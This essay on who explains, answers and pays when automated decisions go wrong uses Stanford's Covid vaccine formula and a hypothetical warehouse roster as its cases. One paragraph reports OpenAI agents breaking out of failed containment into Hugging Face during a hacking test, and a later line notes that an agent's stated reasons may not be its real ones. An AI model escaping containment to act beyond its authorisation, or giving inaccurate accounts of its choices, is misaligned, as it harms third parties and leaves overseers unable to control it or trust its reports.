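In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, drew up a list of staff to receive its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that the list included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who often treated Covid patients. When these doctors protested, leaders pointed to the algorithm that had produced the list.

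It was a scoring formula written by people, with no machine learning. MIT Technology Review published its terms, which gave points for factors such as age and the rate of infection in a person's job or department. The formula put residents at a disadvantage because most were young and, as they understood it, because they had no fixed location to enter. Anyone who counted the residents on the list would have found that about half of one per cent of them had a place. The chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had identified the error on a Tuesday and released the plan that Thursday without revising it. If so, the omission began as a mistake in the formula, but leaders had decided to let it stand by the time the residents heard about it.

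Pointing to the algorithm explained little, because residents still needed someone to tell them what it counted and why, and it could not get them vaccines. Stanford's leaders eventually apologised, took responsibility and promised to revise the plan. They could have done all of this whether or not anyone had foreseen the result.

DeBardeleben objects to the similar claim that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. People made all the choices that allowed the roughly 17,600 actions that followed, although no person directed each one.

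### Three explanations for one Saturday

A worker would receive the same message, "Saturday, 22:00 to 06:00, dock 4," whether the employer had set an objective that counted only wages, a software update had disabled a rule against working a third Saturday, or a manager had approved the roster without looking at it.

| | Wrong objective | Software fault | Unread approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Employer | Employer, using facts from the vendor | Employer and manager |
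| Who is to blame | Whoever approved the objective | Vendor if it tested carelessly; employer if it ignored a warning | Manager if she could have checked; otherwise whoever set her workload |
| Who pays, if anyone owes money | Employer | Employer, which may reclaim it from the vendor | Employer |
| Who puts it right | Employer changes the objective | Employer corrects the roster; vendor repairs the software | Employer corrects the roster and the approval process |

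The first possible cause is a wrong objective. The cheapest roster costs £9,000 and includes the worker on Saturday, while the cheapest one that gives her the night off costs £9,012. The firm made her work a third Saturday to save £12, although nobody there compared the two. To prove this, the firm needs the exact objective used that week, the data that went into it, and the name of whoever approved it. An engineer can then rerun the roster with a £13 charge for any third Saturday. If she is no longer assigned the shift, the missing charge explains the assignment. Earlier complaints matter too, because an executive who overlooked weekends when the system was new is less to blame than one who kept the objective after ten people had objected.

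For the software fault, suppose the employer did forbid third Saturdays, but an update made the program lose the previous month's roster. Running the same data through the old and new versions would show the difference, if somebody had kept both version numbers and the input files. Release notes and error reports would show whether the vendor knew. The same records might instead clear the vendor by showing that an office clerk had entered one of the worker's Saturdays as leave, so the program applied the rule correctly to false data.

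If the vendor tested the update properly and the employer had no reason to suspect a problem, nobody is to blame, but the employer still owes the worker an explanation and a corrected roster. She shouldn't have to pursue a software company she has no contract with.

In the third case, the system flagged the third Saturday, and the manager approved all 400 assignments 40 seconds after opening the roster. If the log recorded only her name and "approved", all the blame would fall on her. The firm also needs to know what her screen showed. If there was only one flag and it was at the top of the page, 40 seconds was plenty of time. If there were 300 flags, and her boss had criticised her the week before for overriding the system, the people who arranged her work deserve most of the blame. The evidence therefore includes her calendar, the number of flags and the firm's response to earlier overrides.

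Firms need fuller records when they use language-model agents, because the same request can produce a different roster the next time. As the dismissal at Andon Market showed, a firm should save its whole exchange with the agent, the documents the agent consulted, the model version and the original output. Asking the agent afterwards why it chose a particular worker is no substitute, because the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

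DeBardeleben recommends keeping logs that nobody can alter and that record the context of each action and who authorised it. The worker will have only the messages on her phone. If the records are missing, it seems fair to resolve the doubt against the employer, which decided what to keep, and not against her or a manager whose name happens to be in the records that remain. The employer can then try to recover its costs from the vendor.

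Correcting the roster to give her the Saturday off may mean a colleague has to work it instead. Whoever makes the correction needs to check his record as well as hers, and has to answer to him for the change.
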